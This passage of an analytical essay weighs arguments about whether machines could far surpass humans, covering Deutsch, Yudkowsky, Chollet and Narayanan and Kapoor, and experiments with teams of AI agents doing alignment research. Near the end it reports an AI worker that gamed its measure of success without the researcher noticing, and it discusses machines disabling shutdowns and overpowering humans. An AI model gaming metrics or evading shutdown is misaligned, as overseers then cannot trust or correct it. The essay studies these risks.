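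Deutsch's argument requires that people can learn any idea, which is a much stronger claim. People have learned quantum mechanics although nothing in their evolution prepared them for it, and that is some evidence for the claim. But Yudkowsky thinks some people probably can't learn linear algebra. A defender of Deutsch can blame poor teaching or lack of interest, and it is hard to see what would settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky also describes a mind more general than ours, which could rewrite its own program to represent any problem it met.

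He grants that people seem able to understand every future technology they can imagine. This is weak evidence of universality, because people could not have listed technologies they couldn't imagine.

If Deutsch is right, machines can differ from humans only in degree. The gap between chimpanzees and humans may include a difference in kind, which machines could not repeat. But a difference in degree could still be very large, as with a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human.

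### The argument over one-time gains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky presents the case for a one-time gain as a series of objections and replies. It begins with the point that humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better, so better brains can't fully explain the Moon landing. He compares this to an investor whose stocks and bonds together returned 20%, where the more the stocks earned, the less the bonds can have earned.

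The first reply is the million-year argument, that communication would not have been enough without better brains. The sceptic answers that if a species either accumulates knowledge or does not, starting to do so was still a one-time gain, and humans have already made it.

Humans pass on skills slowly and imperfectly through speech. Machines might transfer whole skills exactly, or run thousands of copies of Einstein that shared every thought. By comparison, Yudkowsky suggests, humans could be only 1% of the way over the threshold of communication.

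The sceptic can accept even this, because the first 1% may be worth more than the rest. A simple formula, which is not Yudkowsky's own, shows how. Suppose that each of N individuals does one unit of thinking, and that each can also use a share c of what all the others have worked out. The thinking available to any one of them is:

1 + c(N − 1)

| Individuals | Share of others' thinking they can use | Units available to each |
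|---|---|---|
| 100 million | None | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 11 |
| 1,000 | All | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1 million |
| 100 million | All | 100 million |

Yudkowsky describes a pattern in which a thousand individuals who share 1% do better than 100 million who share nothing, but a thousand who share everything do much worse than 100 million who share 1%. A small group of perfectly coordinated machines therefore might not overtake humanity.

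The formula also shows that the sceptic's reply leaves room for a further gain, which would be smaller than the first but still enormous. For a population of 100 million, the first 1% of sharing multiplies the thinking available by a million, and the other 99% multiplies it by another 100. The number of machines can grow too. However, the formula assumes that nobody repeats anybody else's work, so it exaggerates the benefit of sharing in a large population.

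Yudkowsky also replies that a pile of uranium bricks full of impurities would not follow the sceptic's pattern, because impurities absorb neutrons and can keep a chain reaction from starting at all. He then asks why, if the first step in communication brought most of the gain, the printing press seemed to bring more than writing or speech had. Printing is only suggestive evidence, since much else changed in the centuries between its invention and the industrial revolution.

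He concludes that every gain is one-time in a sense, because nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and that this is no reason to expect new gains to stop at the human level. He is willing to believe that human ancestors crossed real thresholds, but doubts that such a young species is already 99% of the way over one, when it could be 10% or 0.03%. He also admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a one-time gain. The argument therefore leaves the size of the remaining gain unknown. The sceptic's case depends on that gain being small, but the sceptic has no measurement to show that it is.

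### Brains or civilisation

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that human power has never come from individual brains, and that most human intelligence is in books, computers and institutions. He wrote that a clever human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". He also argued that no individual can build an AI more intelligent than they are, although a civilisation may. People with exceptional IQs do not take over the world, he added, and he expected that a superhuman brain in a human body would not either.

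Yudkowsky usually tests arguments that machines couldn't far surpass humans by asking whether they would also have ruled out humans. No chimpanzee has ever built a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to infer that no primate could. People with high IQs don't show how far minds can vary, either. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes and half the population has each one. Only one person in 1,024 would inherit all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Large new abilities therefore don't appear in single individuals, and geniuses have much the same mental machinery as everyone else.

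This answers the point about IQ well, but not the point about civilisation. On that point, Yudkowsky relies on AlphaGo Zero, which needed no human games, but Go is unusually easy to learn alone. Chollet also claims that the surrounding economy limits what any one part of it can do. Yudkowsky replies that somebody could once have said that the supply of wild food would always limit a cleverer ape, but humans then started farming.

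Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor revived the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They point out that modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but have far more power, meaning the ability to change their environment. They attribute the difference to technology and see AI as more technology, so they think the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI. They expect AI to far outperform such people at only a few tasks, like chess, where speed matters a great deal. They predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting elections, where chance limits everyone, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

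Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is useful only while people contribute something. If a person merely approves what the AI proposes, the two together are no more capable than the AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a person can do little better than defer to the machine. Mathematics may be going the same way, now that a model can find the core of a major algorithm without human input. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* raises the same worry about work. When machines replaced muscles, people moved to jobs that needed brains, and it is unclear where they would move if AI took over those jobs too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that more and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control.

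If human power comes from civilisation, a better comparison for humanity is a large population of machines that learn from one another, not a single machine.

### Machines that share what they learn

Such a population would have several advantages over a human one. A commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, whereas a computer might copy an AI expert in minutes. The commenter also notes that a finding can go unused for years before anyone in another field sees that it matters. A machine with expert knowledge of every field could see the connection at once.

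Another commenter imagines being awake for one day a month while everyone else carries on as normal. The rest of the world would be moving only about 30 times faster, but the commenter expects to be overwhelmed after a few such days.

Speed helps most with work in which each step depends on the last. Yudkowsky calculates that a conversation with one remark every five seconds would contain about 10¹² remarks after 150,000 years. A computer processor from 2013 performs about 100 times that many operations in a day, though each operation is far simpler than a remark.

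Fast thinkers may still have to wait for the world. Doubling the speed of astronomers' thoughts, Yudkowsky observes, would mostly double their frustration about telescope time. If a share w of research time goes on waiting, and thinking becomes s times faster, research as a whole speeds up by this factor:

1/(w + (1 − w)/s)

In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky suggests that making AI researchers 1,000 times faster might speed up progress only 50 times. That implies that waiting takes up about 2% of their time. If waiting took up half, no increase in the speed of thought could more than double the pace. He takes the fact that most laboratories close at night as a hint that the share is usually low. By contrast, telescopes and particle accelerators, which are scarce, run around the clock.

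Recent experiments put small teams of AI agents to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model. A score of 1 meant that the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. According to a summary of the experiment, *Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents were nine copies of Claude that shared a forum and a store of code, and two human experts had reached 0.23 in seven days.

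The agents had more working time, since even without sleep, two people could work only 336 hours in a week. Machines would have this advantage outside the experiment too. But the score does not show how much the agents gained from sharing, because nine agents working separately would also have had nine chances to find a good method.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them and tried again. Their best methods reduced all ten failures and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also did better than those of 28 experienced people, who had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same tests. Anthropic's *Automated researchers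 mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the people.

The result shows what easily repeated attempts can achieve, but not that the agents' first ideas were better, because the people had a single attempt and the agents could revise. Chen and colleagues also found that giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. At least on problems with a clear score, this counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people working with AI will keep up with AI alone.

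These projects are too short to show whether machine knowledge would keep growing or level off. An experimenter could find out by giving each new team of agents the previous team's notes and code, and comparing these teams with ones that start from nothing. As with animals, the outcome would depend on whether the agents add useful methods faster than they lose them or let them become hard to find among bad ones.

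### Power without incomprehensible thoughts

Machines could overpower humans without having thoughts that humans can't understand. A hundred million machines as capable as good engineers, working day and night and sharing what they learned, might develop technology much faster than people could respond to it. Human groups with the same kind of mind have already differed greatly in power. In the nineteenth century, weapons and medicines that Europeans had accumulated, rather than better brains, helped European states conquer much of Africa.

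Vinding and Deutsch could therefore be right about understanding, and humans could still lose control. Vinding says his essay is not an argument for complacency. He objects that the comparison with chimpanzees focuses attention on one machine suddenly becoming superior, rather than on institutions and the wider economy.

The more capable side does not win every conflict. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that a driver who visibly cannot swerve beats a cleverer one who can. People could apply this by setting up an automatic shutdown that nobody can negotiate away. This would work only if the machine could not disable the shutdown, and machines could also make binding commitments of their own.

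Miles worries instead that only one species in a billion has evolved compassion, and that AI built by imitating biology is a billion times more likely to lack it. That figure is a poor guide to AI, because developers train models on human writing and can choose which behaviour to reward. They may reward the wrong behaviour, but that risk doesn't depend on how many species have evolved compassion.

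The comparison with chimpanzees also leaves out an advantage that humans have. People make AI and can test it, change it and agree on rules for it, while chimpanzees had no part in making humans and could do none of this with our ancestors. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, and focus on preventing that capability from turning into power. They recommend auditing systems before release, monitoring them in use, giving each one only the access it needs, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. They put less trust in having a person approve every action, because this tends to end with the person approving actions without properly checking them, or with a less careful competitor winning the business.

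All of these measures require people to see what the machines are doing, which is already difficult. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes an automated research project in which an AI worker spent some of its time gaming the measure of success. The researcher in charge knew the task well but did not notice the gaming, and the team discovered it only when they analysed the logs.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a more general danger. Important parts of alignment research have no clear score, so AI systems could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor people notice. Developers would then trust a safety method that did not work, even if no AI had tried to deceive them. The experiments with teams of agents largely avoided this problem by using tasks that a computer could score.

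People may have to rely on automated research to make AI safe. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that this could take a great deal of work in a short time, and that humans are slow and few. The numbers and speed that could make machines dangerous might also help people study them. But if people can no longer check the results, they will need machines to check other machines' work, and copies of the same model are likely to miss the same mistakes.
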